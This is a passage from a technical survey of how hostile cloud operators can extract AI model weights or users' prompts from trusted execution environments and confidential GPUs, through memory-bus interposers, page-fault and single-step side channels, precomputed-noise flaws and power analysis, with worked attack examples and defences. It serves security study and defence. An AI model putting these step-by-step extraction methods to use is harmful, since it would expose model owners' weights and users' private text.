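De Meulemeester and colleagues say DDRop can interfere with VMs protected by AMD's SEV-SNP by making them use old data, but they describe turning on debugging and forging attestation reports only for TDX. Old data can still do serious harm on an AMD server. Staleus, which also made a component read out-of-date values, turned on debugging in a VM that had already passed attestation. Staleus was a software attack, however, and AMD has fixed the flaw it used.

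### Whether physical attacks count

AMD announced no mitigations for TEE.fail in its bulletin *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), saying that SEV-SNP was never meant to stop physical attacks. Intel and AMD gave the same reason for treating Battering RAM as out of scope, according to SecurityWeek. Both companies expect data centre operators to keep attackers away from the hardware.

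Chuang and colleagues reply that many customers use TEEs because they don't want to trust that operator. Some blockchain networks let anyone join with their own server, wherever it is, if it produces a valid attestation report. The owner can open the server at any time. Supporters of these networks have argued that physical attacks need a laboratory and expensive equipment, but that argument is hard to maintain now that hobbyists can afford the parts.

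De Meulemeester and colleagues make a similar point about ordinary clouds, since providers offer confidential computing as protection even from themselves. The paper lists as threats technicians and contractors with access to the racks, people who tamper with servers during delivery, and governments that compel a provider to cooperate.

AMD's position is at least consistent with its narrow claim to stop cold-boot attacks. Deterministic encryption works well against a cold-boot thief, who gets only one snapshot of the memory and so has no earlier ciphertext to compare, but it fails against someone who can watch the memory for longer.

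The risk depends on who runs the data centre. TEE.fail and DDRop both require control of the server's software as well as access to its hardware. A large provider can give these powers to different employees, so that one dishonest technician can't carry out the attack alone. At a small company that rents out a few dozen GPU servers, the same person may have both. Some services have started to check that a machine is in a known data centre before they trust its attestation report.

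### What it would take to restore freshness

Intel's SGX used to have stronger encryption. The version for personal computers checked that nobody had altered the data (integrity) or restored an old version (freshness), but it could protect at most 512 megabytes of memory, too little for a 140-gigabyte language model. Chuang and colleagues write that Intel dropped these checks on servers to raise the limit to 1 terabyte.

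One way to restore both guarantees is to give each block of memory a counter, *n*, which goes up by one with every write. The mask then depends on the counter as well as the address:

*m = T(a, n)*

If a program writes the same value twice, the masks differ and so do the ciphertexts, which removes the signal that HyperTheft, Heracles and TEE.fail rely on. The processor also stores a short code, called a tag, with each block. It uses a secret key to calculate the tag from the ciphertext, the address and the counter, so an attacker who changes the ciphertext can't calculate the right tag for it.

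The counters need protection too. An attacker who can put back an old block could also put back its old counter and tag, and the three would match. The processor doesn't have room for billions of counters, so most have to stay in main memory. The usual solution is a tree in which each group of counters gets a counter and tag of its own, each group of those gets another, and so on up to a single root that never leaves the chip. To confirm a block is current, the processor checks the path from the block up to the root.

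The overhead grows with the amount of memory. Suppose each 64-byte block has an 8-byte counter and an 8-byte tag, and each group in the tree has eight members. For 512 megabytes of memory, the counters and tags take up 128 megabytes and the tree has eight levels; for 1 terabyte, they take up 256 gigabytes and the tree has 12. The processor can cache the most-used counters, but many memory reads would still need extra reads to verify the data.

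Protecting a model's weights would add less overhead than protecting most data. The weights don't change while the model is running, so one counter could cover a large region. The intermediate results change constantly and would need the full scheme, but they usually take up less space.

Integrity tags alone are not enough. TDX's stronger mode adds a cryptographic integrity check but no freshness check, which would detect old data being replayed, and DDRop could still forge a measurement in that mode.

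Software updates can't add the missing protection to existing servers. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update can change the memory encryption engine, because it is part of the chip's hardware. The researchers consider making fresh encryption fast enough for a terabyte of memory an open research problem, and they expect attacks on the memory bus to keep working for the foreseeable future.

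## What a hostile host learns by watching execution

An operator can watch a confidential VM run even without reading its memory or recording its ciphertext. The hypervisor still schedules the VM, supplies its memory pages, carries out its disk reads and handles its interrupts, and a hostile operator can use each of these jobs to take measurements. These measurements are much less noisy than a co-tenant's, because the operator can keep other programs off the victim's core, fix the processor's clock speed and pause the VM at any moment.

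### Page faults, single steps and counters

The oldest method uses page faults. The hypervisor marks one of the VM's 4-kilobyte memory pages as unavailable. When the VM next uses that page, the processor stops it and hands control to the hypervisor, which notes the page, makes it available again and lets the VM continue. Doing this with many pages gives the operator an ordered list of the pages the program used. Intel's TDX denies the hypervisor access to the page tables, but *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues) obtained the same list with Intel's commands for managing a VM's memory.

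One page can hold several functions, or a loop that runs a thousand times, so the list of pages gives only a coarse record of execution. The operator can get more detail by single-stepping, which uses a timer to interrupt the VM after every instruction. The operator then counts the instructions the program runs on each page and measures how long each instruction takes. *SEV-Step* (2023) showed that this works reliably on SEV-SNP.

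Processors also have performance counters, which record events such as cache misses so that programmers can tune their code. *CounterSEVeillance* found that a malicious hypervisor can observe 228 kinds of event in an SEV-SNP VM. An operator who also single-steps the VM can link each event to one instruction and see, for example, which branch the program took.

The host can tell from the cache which 64-byte piece of a page the program used. On TDX, a hypervisor that tries to read a VM's memory gets only a fixed pattern, but the time the read takes depends on whether the VM has touched the data. Hornetz and colleagues measured about 350 clock cycles when it had not, and over 150 more on one recent Xeon when it had.

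Zhang, Cheu and colleagues (2025), in *SNPeek*, built a toolkit that records page, cache, counter and ciphertext traces from ordinary SEV-SNP servers. They tested it on private data services, not on AI models. In one result, a program inside the VM that cooperated with the hypervisor sent it data through these traces at 497 kilobits per second. At that rate, malicious code that could read a model with 70 billion 16-bit weights would need 26 days to send them all out.

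### Reading the architecture from instruction times

A neural-network program calls different functions for different types of layer and repeats its loops more often when a layer is larger. A detailed enough execution trace therefore reveals the model's architecture. In *DNN Latency Sequencing*, Park, Kong and colleagues extracted the architectures of networks running inside SGX by single-stepping them and timing every instruction.

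A host can learn almost nothing from the time one instruction takes, because many instructions take about equally long. The times of a longer sequence of instructions form a pattern that can identify a function. Park and colleagues recorded traces from 300 randomly generated networks and trained a classifier to match each stretch of a trace to a function. The order of the functions then reveals the type of each layer, and the number of times a loop repeats reveals sizes, such as how many outputs a layer has.

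They tested the method on 100 other random networks with each of three software libraries. On average, it recovered 97.3 percent of a network's architecture with Darknet, 96.4 percent with TensorFlow Lite and 93.6 percent with ONNX Runtime. It always got the number of layers right but was less accurate on some other details. For example, it correctly recovered the size of Darknet's pooling windows, which condense an image between layers, only 71 percent of the time.

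The attacker must know which library and version the victim uses and be able to run the victim repeatedly, since Park and colleagues averaged 50 traces of each network to reduce noise. The attack recovers no weights, but it can help someone fool the model. Park and colleagues altered images to mislead their reconstruction of LeNet, a small image classifier, and 57.8 percent of them also misled the original. Images made using four well-known architectures instead misled LeNet at most 34 percent of the time.

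This leak matters little to an owner who has fine-tuned a public language model, because the architecture is already public.

### Why a dense layer hides its weights

A dense layer, in which every input affects every output, computes each output *yᵢ* from the inputs *xⱼ* and the weights *Wᵢⱼ*:

*yᵢ = Wᵢ₁x₁ + Wᵢ₂x₂ + … + Wᵢₙxₙ*

As with the cache attacks described earlier, the fixed order of these operations hides the weights, so two models of the same shape produce the same page, cache-access and instruction-count traces. The host can still observe effects of the values themselves, such as changes in the speed of Intel's AMX unit.

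Between layers, however, the program applies an activation function to each output, and this function may contain branches. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (Spielman, Oswald and colleagues, 2025) used such branches to recover actual weights from a network in SGX.

The attack's main target was the exponential function in SGX's mathematical library. If the input is greater than about 88.72, the result is too large for the number format, so the function returns early, after 17 instructions. Suppose a neuron multiplies the attacker's input by a secret weight and passes the product to this function. The attacker varies the input to find the point where the function starts returning early. If that happens at an input of 3.2164, the weight must be 88.72168 / 3.2164, or about 27.58. A real neuron adds up several weighted inputs and a constant called the bias, so the attacker finds one such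 point for each unknown and solves the resulting equations.

The network in the main test predicted insurance costs. Its first layer had 11 inputs and 100 neurons, giving 1,200 secret weights and biases. Spielman and colleagues recovered all of them with an average error below 1 percent, using about 20 queries for each, or 24,000 in total, plus some to calibrate the attack. A few recovered values were much less accurate than average.

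Deeper layers are harder to attack because the attacker can send them only values that the earlier layers can produce. If the first layer ends with a sigmoid function, its outputs lie between 0 and 1, so the next layer may never reach a threshold as high as 88.72. In a smaller network, Spielman and colleagues got partial information about the second layer but couldn't solve for its weights.

The method would not scale to a large language model. A single matrix in Llama-2-7b, a fairly small model, has about 45 million weights (4,096 by 11,008). At 20 queries per weight, that matrix alone would take about 900 million queries. Users of a language model also send tokens rather than arbitrary numbers, so the attacker couldn't freely choose the inputs even to the first layer.

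### Decision trees

Much of the AI that banks and hospitals use consists of decision trees, not neural networks. At each step, a tree compares one feature of the input with a threshold, and the result determines which comparison comes next. Almost everything the owner wants to keep secret therefore affects which branches the program takes.

Sander, Rabich and colleagues (2026), in *TrEEStealer*, copied decision trees by sending queries and watching which branches the program took. Suppose a lender's tree first checks whether an applicant's income is above 30,000. The attacker sends an application with every value at its maximum and sees the program go left. They then lower one value at a time. When lowering the income sends the program right, the attacker knows that the first check is on income. They find the threshold by repeatedly halving the range of possible incomes. If incomes run from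 0 to 100,000, finding the threshold to within 100 takes ten queries. The attacker then moves on to the next check, using what earlier queries revealed about it.

On ten datasets, the copied trees matched the originals' answers on all the training data. Copying a tree took between 55 queries, for one with 17 nodes, and 20,632, for one with 469. Copies made by an earlier attack, which used only the tree's answers, matched the original on 82 percent of a spam dataset and 54 percent of a diabetes dataset.

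Those results assume a perfect record of the branches. Sander and colleagues then showed how to obtain one from real servers. On SEV-SNP, they single-stepped the VM on a Zen 3 processor and read two performance counters after each instruction. On SGX, they read the register in which Intel's branch predictor stores its recent history. The register holds 194 taken branches, but leaving the protected program fills 103 of those places. With the mlpack library, the remaining 91 cover about eleven levels of a tree, and six of the ten test trees were deeper.

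Owners often combine many decision trees and take a majority vote of their outputs. This hides the answer at the end of each path but not the questions along it. Sander and colleagues expect that an attacker could estimate the hidden answers, but they haven't tested this.

### What language models leak

The two attacks on language models in TDX virtual machines recover users' text and not weights.

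Hornetz and colleagues attacked the tokenizer, which splits a prompt into tokens before the model processes it. The tokenizer looks up each piece of text in a table, and each piece has its own place in memory. The attacker first sends their own prompts to learn which place belongs to which piece. A single trace of another user's prompt is then enough to reconstruct most of it. The reconstructions were on average 91.5 percent similar to the originals for Llama 3.2 and 94.2 percent for Gemma 3. Tokenizers usually run on the CPU, so the attack works even when the model runs on a GPU. The attacker needs the model's vocabulary, which is public for most models, but does not need its weights.

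For any given token, many of a language model's neurons output zero or close to it, and some programs save time by skipping the weights that these outputs would multiply. *SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) exploits this shortcut. In most of the models tested, the skipped weights for one neuron fill 8 kilobytes, or two memory pages, so the operator can tell from page faults whether that neuron was active.

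Jo and colleagues watched 100 neurons in the first layer and recorded a yes-or-no value from each one for every token. They then ran their own copy of the model and tried likely next tokens until one produced the same pattern. On five models with about 7 or 8 billion weights, they recovered prompts and answers almost perfectly. They scored above 0.95 on BLEU, which measures overlap with the original text and is 1 for a complete match. The spying slowed the model by 3.7 to 7.2 percent, which a customer might not notice.

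This attack needs a copy of the weights, so it threatens the users of a public model more than the owner of a secret one. It also works if the owner has added a private LoRA adapter. With 200 neurons, four of the five models still scored at least 0.98, although the adapter stayed secret. For models that use the activation function ReLU, each yes-or-no value also shows whether a weighted sum was positive. This gives some information about the weights, but Jo and colleagues didn't try to recover any from it.

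Other shortcuts leak for the same reason, because the program does different work for different data:

- If the experts in a mixture-of-experts model occupy separate pages, page faults show which ones the model chose for each token. With enough of these choices, an attacker could train a copy of the router, the part that makes them. The router is small, though. To choose among 64 experts from 4,096 numbers, it needs about 262,000 weights, while the experts may have billions.
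- A network that stops early runs fewer instructions, so single-stepping shows where it stopped.
- If the owner has permanently removed weights close to zero, the program may store only the rest and fetch only the inputs they need. The addresses of those inputs then reveal roughly where the remaining weights are, though not their values.

### AMD's position

*SNPeek* (2026), AMD's response to the toolkit, describes all of the toolkit's techniques as known, documented and outside SEV-SNP's threat model. It lists affected products from Zen 3 to Zen 5. AMD took the same view in the bulletin on quality-of-service features mentioned earlier. Zhang and colleagues note that Intel and Arm also exclude leaks through page tables and caches from their threat models.

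AMD does offer some protection:

| What the operator watches | Finest detail | Defence on AMD processors |
|---|---|---|
| Page faults | 4-kilobyte page | None |
| Cache | 64 bytes | None |
| Timer interrupts | One instruction | Secure TSC, a trusted clock that helps the VM notice frequent interrupts |
| Performance counters | One instruction, with single-stepping | Counter virtualisation on Zen 5 |
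| Ciphertext | 16-byte block | Ciphertext hiding on Zen 5 |

Counter virtualisation limits what the hypervisor can learn from the counters while the VM runs. It should block the method that Sander and colleagues used on SEV-SNP, but an operator could still single-step the VM and count its instructions. According to Zhang and colleagues, Linux's KVM hypervisor supported neither of the two Zen 5 features in December 2025. An owner who wants this protection has to check that both the processor and the provider's hypervisor support it.

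### Could an AI model run in constant time?

AMD again recommends constant-time code for the remaining leaks. If the operator can watch pages and count instructions, the program has to take the same branches, use the same addresses and run the same number of instructions whatever the secret is. Zhang and colleagues call this impractical for software in general. For an AI model, the extra computation depends on how much work the program normally skips.

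The matrix multiplications in a dense layer already conform to most of this advice, so they need little change. Activation functions may need new code, but they are a small part of the computation. The Llama-2-7b matrix described above requires 4,096 multiplications per neuron, so a constant-time activation function that took 100 extra operations would add only about 2.4 percent to the layer's operations. It might add nothing, because fast mathematical libraries already avoid branches to process many numbers at once.

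Protecting users' text adds more overhead. A program can hide which token it is looking up by reading the whole table that turns tokens into vectors every time. For Llama-2-7b, this table has 32,000 rows of 4,096 16-bit numbers, or 262 megabytes. The model already reads about 14 gigabytes of weights to generate each token for a single user, so reading the whole table would add about 2 percent. For Gemma-7b, whose table has 256,000 rows, it would add roughly 10 percent. Hornetz and colleagues also built a tokenizer whose memory accesses don't depend on the text, and they consider its overhead acceptable.

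The length of an answer is harder to hide, because the operator can count the tokens unless every answer takes as long as the longest one allowed.

Following the advice slows models most when they save time by skipping work. Turning off the shortcut that Jo and colleagues attacked can lose up to a twofold speedup. If a mixture-of-experts model normally uses 8 of 128 experts for each token, a constant-time version would run all 128, which is 16 times the work in those layers. Few owners would accept that, since the design is meant to avoid running every expert.

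Oblivious RAM is an alternative that repeatedly moves data in memory so that an observer learns nothing from the addresses. But moving an expert's weights after every use would also be slow. Owners could instead shuffle the weights once, before loading the model, and encrypt the file, which would add less overhead. Jo and colleagues point out that an attacker who can send queries could still learn the new arrangement.

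A decision tree is much easier to protect because it is small enough for the program to evaluate every question and then select the right answer without branching. The spam tree that Sander and colleagues tested has 206 questions, and an ordinary run evaluates fewer than 30 of them. Evaluating them all takes at least seven times as many comparisons, but a modern processor can do 206 comparisons in well under a millisecond.

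Even careful source code can leak once a compiler has translated it into machine instructions. Optimised versions of mlpack had no vulnerable branch when compiled with GCC, but they did when compiled with Clang. In a TensorFlow library for small devices, Spielman and colleagues found that ReLU was safe at the default setting but leaked when they turned optimisation off. They also found that PyTorch's sigmoid function leaked, and that its softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, was safe only if the processor reported support for certain fast instructions. Inside SGX, a program usually has to rely on the operator's software to find out whether the processor supports them, so a hostile operator could report that it doesn't and make the program run the leaky version.

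## Confidential computing on GPUs

A confidential VM protects data in the processor's main memory, but a large language model usually runs on a GPU, which keeps the weights in its own memory. On an ordinary server, the host's administrators can read and change that memory directly. The weights also travel to the GPU over PCIe, the standard link between a processor and its attached devices. The Hermes attack copied a whole model from traffic on this link.

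The confidential VM can't solve this alone. Devices have no access to its private memory, so anything it sends to a disk or a network card goes through a shared buffer that the host can read. This is harmless for a disk, because the VM encrypts the data first and the disk can store it encrypted. A GPU has to decrypt the weights to multiply by them, so the host must be unable to access the GPU while it works.

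NVIDIA first offered confidential computing on a GPU in 2023, with the Hopper-generation H100. It works only with a confidential VM, such as one running on SEV-SNP or TDX. NVIDIA has published few details, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, worked out much of the design in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026). They recorded what the open parts of NVIDIA's driver did and compared the results with the company's patents. They tested one H100 attached to an SEV-SNP virtual machine.

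### Starting in confidential mode

The operator turns confidential mode on by changing a setting stored on the GPU card, which takes effect at the next reset. Several small processors inside the GPU then start in turn, beginning with the Foundation Security Processor. NVIDIA's driver, running in the VM, gives this processor the firmware for the GPU System Processor, which manages the rest of the chip. The Foundation Security Processor starts the firmware only if it carries NVIDIA's signature. Another small processor, SEC2, appears to set aside most of the GPU's memory as a protected region.

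A firewall in the GPU then blocks the host from the protected region and from nearly all the control registers. Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading all 4.2 million positions in the H100's register space. In ordinary mode, 7.94 percent returned a non-zero value. In confidential mode, only 1,042 (0.02 percent) did. NVIDIA hasn't explained what most of these registers do, so outsiders can't tell whether leaving them open is safe.

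### How the weights reach the GPU

The driver and the GPU System Processor use a Diffie-Hellman exchange to establish a shared secret that the host can't work out even if it reads every message. They derive 44 keys from this secret, 32 of them for the copy engines, which move data into and out of the GPU. The rest protect commands, error reports and other management traffic.

To load a model, the VM decrypts the stored weights with the owner's key inside its private memory, then encrypts them again with a copy engine's key. It puts the result in a staging buffer, a part of main memory that both the host and the GPU can read. A copy engine fetches the ciphertext, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into the protected region.

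This encryption is stronger than the encryption of a server's main memory. Each message uses a new counter value, so the same weights produce different ciphertext every time. The GPU keeps its own count and rejects replayed messages, which gives the link the freshness that SEV-SNP and TDX lack.

Gu and colleagues could not confirm every step in the transfer of model weights, because it goes through closed-source parts of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs. They saw CUDA collect the copy-engine keys and call encryption functions, and inferred the rest. They list the security of this path as unknown.

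### Whether the GPU's memory is encrypted

Hopper GPUs do not encrypt their memory. The H100 holds model weights in readable form in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in the same sealed package as the GPU chip. NVIDIA assumes that nobody can tap the connections inside the package. Gu and colleagues consider such an attack difficult and likely to destroy the chip and, like NVIDIA, leave it out of scope.

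This assumption is fairly reasonable. Main memory modules plug into sockets, so an attacker can insert a $159 interposer between the module and the board, but HBM has no socket where one could be inserted. Against an attacker with such a device, unencrypted HBM is probably safer than encrypted main memory.

Later products differ in what they encrypt:

| GPU | GPU memory | Links between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
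| H100 and H200 (Hopper) | Unencrypted, inside the package | Unencrypted |
| B200 (Blackwell) | Apparently unencrypted, inside the package | Encrypted |
| RTX PRO 6000 (Blackwell) | Encrypted, outside the package | Not supported in confidential mode as of August 2025 |
| Rubin | Unclear | Encrypted |

In its August release notes, NVIDIA (2025) mentions memory encryption only for the RTX PRO 6000, whose memory chips are outside the package. For Rubin, the newest generation, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises to protect GPU memory, and StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* describes "every bus encrypted in transit". Neither statement settles whether the HBM is encrypted, because a firewall can protect memory without encrypting it, and the encrypted buses may be only those between chips.

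### Several GPUs

A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights doesn't fit in an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory, so owners divide it among several GPUs. On Hopper GPUs, they can use Protected PCIe mode, which gives one VM all eight GPUs in a server and the four switches that connect them. This mode encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs but, for speed, leaves NVLink traffic between the GPUs unencrypted.

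Other customers can't use the NVLink connections, because the VM has all of them. Somebody who attached a probe to the board might still read the traffic. Each GPU normally receives its share of the weights over PCIe, so NVLink would carry mostly intermediate results. These could reveal users' text and would be useful for training a substitute model.

Blackwell also encrypts NVLink. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a mode in which one VM can use up to eight Blackwell GPUs, but the driver NVIDIA released the month the paper came out allowed only one. NVIDIA called the limit temporary, and Intel (2026) now lists multi-GPU attestation for the B200, which suggests that NVIDIA has lifted it.

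Blackwell's hardware can also work without the staging buffer. With this method, called Trusted I/O, circuits at both ends of the PCIe link encrypt the traffic, and the GPU reads the VM's private memory directly. The processor and any switch on the way must support it too. Gu and colleagues report that NVIDIA's drivers still used staging buffers on both generations, and that Linux gained its first support for the new method in February 2026. Direct access is faster, but the owner has to trust the GPU more, because malicious firmware on the GPU could read the VM's memory rather than only the data the VM has sent it.

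Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the protected area to a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. NVIDIA also makes the CPUs, so the attacks on SEV-SNP and TDX don't carry over directly, but the model's owner depends on one company for both the CPU and GPU parts of the TEE. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists CoreWeave, Lambda and Microsoft Azure among the cloud providers adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing.

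### What the host can still see and change

The driver sends commands to the GPU System Processor through queues in shared memory. Gu and colleagues found that the driver encrypts the commands but not the queues' headers. A host can find the queues by searching memory for a page whose first entry is the page's own address. The headers then show which commands are active and how many pieces each has. If a command has more than one piece, the number of pieces is often enough to identify it.

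The host can also change the headers, which might make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands. Gu and colleagues call this a partial loss of integrity, but they didn't use it to corrupt a model's answers or extract any weights.

The time a transfer takes partly reveals its size. The team timed 4,394 transfers between the driver and the GPU System Processor. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, while 4,096-byte transfers took clearly longer. However, these transfers carried management data, and the model's weights travel separately through the copy engines.

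The host could estimate the size of a model without timing anything, by adding up the traffic through the staging buffer while the weights load, because this kind of encryption doesn't change the length of the data. A total of 140 gigabytes would suggest 70 billion 16-bit weights or 140 billion 8-bit ones. Later, the host could tell from small transfers back to the VM when the model produces each token. If the model is too big for the GPU and parts of it move in and out during use, the host could also see when they move.

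Another weakness is in how the GPU erases memory that a program no longer needs. SEC2 checks a signature on each erase command, so the host can't forge one, but the commands are readable. SEC2 can decrypt data but not encrypt it, and the signal it sends when the erase is done is unprotected. If the host faked this signal, the driver might treat the memory as erased when it still held data.

Gu and colleagues reported these findings to NVIDIA. They recommend encrypting the headers and making the management transfers take the same time regardless of size.

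The confidential VM is a more serious weak point than any of these leaks because it holds the keys for the link and controls the GPU. An operator who breaks into the VM, for example with Staleus or Mior on an unpatched AMD server, could decrypt the weights on their way to the GPU or make the GPU send them back. Keeping the weights in GPU memory therefore doesn't protect them if SEV-SNP or TDX fails.

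### A report from somebody else's GPU

Before sending the weight key, the owner needs proof that the GPU is genuine and in confidential mode. Each GPU has a unique identity key, fixed in the chip during manufacture, which certifies a second key that signs attestation reports. A checking program in the VM sends the GPU a random number and receives a signed report containing that number and up to 64 measurements of the GPU's firmware and settings. The program checks with NVIDIA whether any of the certificates involved have been revoked, then compares the measurements with NVIDIA's published values.

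The owner may also want to check the program that will use the weights. Many providers manage their customers' programs with Kubernetes, whose administrators can open a command line inside a confidential VM, and the VM and the GPU would still pass attestation. In *ENCLAVEX*, Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) built a system that releases the key only to the AI program, and only after the program, the VM and the GPU have all passed attestation.

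In the TEE.fail attack described earlier, Chuang and colleagues passed NVIDIA's GPU attestation with a genuine report from another computer. They used their stolen Intel key to make ordinary programs look as if they ran in a TDX virtual machine. Two applications built on dstack, a toolkit for running software in TDX, passed the attestation this way, and one of them was a front end for a language model.

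This worked because the GPU's report doesn't identify the VM or the processor it is attached to. It proves only that a genuine GPU in the right state exists somewhere. The random number shows that the report is new, but an attacker can send the number to a distant GPU and return its report. Normally the processor's report guards against this by showing that the VM runs a trustworthy driver, which has its own encrypted session with the GPU. If the attacker can forge the processor's report, there is no reliable evidence that the driver is trustworthy.

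Intel now offers to check the VM and the GPU in one combined procedure, but two valid attestation reports can still come from different machines unless something in the reports links them. It is unclear whether anyone has fixed this problem.

Even a reliable tie would not have protected the weights, because this attacker could have bought a confidential GPU and attached it to the fake VM. The attacker could then have read the keys for the link, which that VM would hold. The fix has to be on the processor's side. Chuang and colleagues suggest that owners accept only specific processors known to be in secure buildings, so that a key stolen from any other processor is useless. Several blockchain services are introducing lists of accepted processors.

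### Side channels inside a confidential GPU

NVIDIA's confidential modes don't let customers share a GPU, which removes most of the leaks that sharing causes. Nertney and Mandakolathur state that each GPU is assigned in full to a single VM, and the August 2025 driver does not support Multi-Process Service in confidential mode. An attacker therefore can't rent a partition of the victim's GPU and use the attacks on Multi-Instance GPU described earlier. This may change, as NVIDIA has applied for a patent on confidential computing with partitioned GPUs.

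Confidential mode also turns off the GPU's performance counters, such as those that revealed NVLink traffic in *NVBleed*. A developer mode turns them back on, but a GPU in that mode fails attestation. The server's management controller can read only general information about the card's health, and the debugging port is closed.

Much less is known about what a hostile host can learn from outside the chip. Nertney and Mandakolathur's discussion of side channels covers management access and performance counters but not the timing of a model's work. Schambach and colleagues exclude side channels from the attacks their system is meant to stop. Gu and colleagues measured the timing of small management transfers but did not try to identify a model or recover its weights.

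Confidential mode doesn't make computations run in constant time. The GPU still works on unencrypted data with the same arithmetic units, so a program that runs faster on some inputs in ordinary mode probably does so in confidential mode too. The host has fewer ways to measure the difference, but it can still time the encrypted traffic, and a user can time the answers.

### Splitting a model between a TEE and an ordinary GPU

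If a GPU has no confidential mode, a model's owner can keep a small part of the work in a TEE on the CPU and leave the heavy multiplication to the unprotected GPU. Researchers developed this approach mainly for phones and other machines outside the owner's control. Early versions kept only the most sensitive layers in the TEE, which left the others open to copying. Later versions scramble all the large weight matrices before giving them to the GPU.

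TransLinkGuard, one such system, shuffles the rows of a weight matrix *W* in a secret order, *ρ*. The TEE has to shuffle the layer's input *a* in the same order or the result will be wrong. The attacker already knows *a*, because the GPU has just computed it, and could work out the order by comparing the input before and after the shuffle. The TEE therefore adds random noise *m* first. The GPU multiplies what it receives by the shuffled weights, *ρᵀW*, and the two shuffles cancel:

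*(a + m)ρ · ρᵀW = aW + mW*

The TEE then subtracts *mW* to get the right answer. But calculating *mW* for new noise takes as much work as the multiplication the TEE gave to the GPU. To save time, designers prepare a few noise vectors and their products with *W* in advance, and mix them in new proportions for each run.

In February 2026, Saini, Jiang and Liu showed in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* that the shortcut of using precomputed noise breaks the protection. No matter how the TEE mixes the stored vectors, the noise stays within the small set of combinations they can form, and an attacker can learn that set by watching enough runs.

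A small example shows how. Suppose the input is (5, 2, 9), the secret order turns it into (9, 5, 2), and the TEE has stored only one noise vector, which becomes (4, 1, 3) after shuffling. The attacker runs the same input twice. The TEE happens to add twice the noise vector in the first run and five times in the second:

| Run | Shuffled input | Noise | What the GPU receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (9, 5, 2) | (8, 2, 6) | (17, 7, 8) |
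| 2 | (9, 5, 2) | (20, 5, 15) | (29, 10, 17) |

The attacker sees only the last column. Subtracting the first run from the second gives (12, 3, 9), so the noise must be a multiple of (4, 1, 3). The attacker then subtracts each possible ordering of 5, 2 and 9 from the first run. Only (9, 5, 2) leaves a multiple of (4, 1, 3), so it must be the secret order.

A real layer has thousands of positions, with too many possible orders to try them all, so Saini and colleagues used linear algebra. They recovered the secrets of one layer of LLaMA-3 8B in about six minutes. At that rate, all 32 layers would take a little over three hours. The attack scales to models with 405 billion weights. It needs no side channel and works even if the TEE is perfectly secure.

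The same shortcut undermines systems that use the TEE to check the GPU's work. Soter, for example, mixes test inputs with known answers into the real data, but builds all the tests from ten stored vectors. Saini and colleagues could tell the tests from the real data, so an attacker who controls the GPU could return correct results for the tests and tamper with everything else.

Fresh noise for every run would stop both attacks, but the TEE would then have to load the full weight matrix and repeat the multiplication itself, leaving little reason to use the GPU.

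## Electromagnetic and power leakage

Memory encryption protects a model's weights on their way to the chip, but the chip has to decrypt them before it can multiply by them. Its circuits draw slightly more power when more of their bits change, and the changing currents give off radio waves. Someone with a probe close to the chip can record either signal and try to work out the weights from it.

Confidential mode doesn't prevent electromagnetic or power leakage on a CPU or a GPU, and neither would memory encryption with freshness. Attestation covers only the chip and its software, so it doesn't detect a probe beside the chip. A dedicated server doesn't help either, because the attacker doesn't need to run a program on it, and it may even give cleaner measurements because no other customer's work adds noise. The attacker needs to know which numbers go into the model. A TEE hides other people's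 prompts from the operator, but the operator can sign up as a customer and send their own.

### How correlation power analysis finds a weight

The usual method, correlation power analysis, comes from attacks on ciphers. Batina and colleagues applied it to neural networks in *CSI NN*. It has four steps:

1. The attacker sends the model many known inputs and records a trace of each run.
2. The attacker guesses a weight and multiplies the guess by each input.
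3. For each product, the attacker predicts how much power the chip would use to store it. On a simple processor, a good prediction is the number of ones in the product's binary form, because the wires all return to zero before each new value. On a GPU, the number of bits that change when the new value replaces the old one can work better.
4. The attacker repeats this for every possible weight and keeps the guess whose predictions best match the measurements.

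A small example uses four inputs and three candidate weights. The true weight is 5, and the measurements include a little noise.

| Input | Measured power | Ones if the weight is 3 | Ones if it is 5 | Ones if it is 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 17.8 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 16.2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 7 | 15.9 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Correlation with the measurements | | 0.07 | 0.996 | −0.26 |

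For example, if the input is 3 and the guess is 5, the product is 15, or 1111 in binary, which has four ones. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match, so the attacker picks 5, the guess whose correlation is closest to 1.

On a real chip, the right guess stands out much less because other circuits are working at the same time. When Batina and colleagues attacked a small image classifier on a 32-bit microcontroller, the correlation for the right weight was only about 0.1, and they needed around 50,000 traces to tell it from the wrong ones.

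Once the attacker has the first layer's weights, they can calculate its outputs, which are the inputs to the second layer, and repeat the attack layer by layer. Batina and colleagues copied a network that recognises handwritten digits and has four hidden layers of 200 neurons, or about 280,000 weights. The copy was right 98.15 percent of the time, compared with 98.16 percent for the original. The recovered weights were off by 0.0025 on average, which hardly matters to a neural network, although a single wrong bit would make a cipher key useless.

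Batina and colleagues say that the effort grows in proportion to the size of the network. That is true of the number of guesses, but Qaiss and colleagues' simulations suggest that the number of traces needed grows exponentially with depth. *CSI NN* tested networks with only a few layers, so its results don't show how well the attack would work on a language model with dozens of layers.

An attacker can recover exact weights from simple hardware. In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) recovered all 32 bits of one weight on a microcontroller. They first recorded 50,000 power traces with weights they had set themselves, to learn how the chip's power use varies with the numbers it multiplies. They then needed 171 further traces for a 99 percent success rate, and 263 for 100 percent. A real attacker could prepare on another chip of the same type, but Fillo and colleagues used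 one board for both stages, which avoided any differences between boards. They also attacked only the first weight in the network.

### Recovering weights from a GPU

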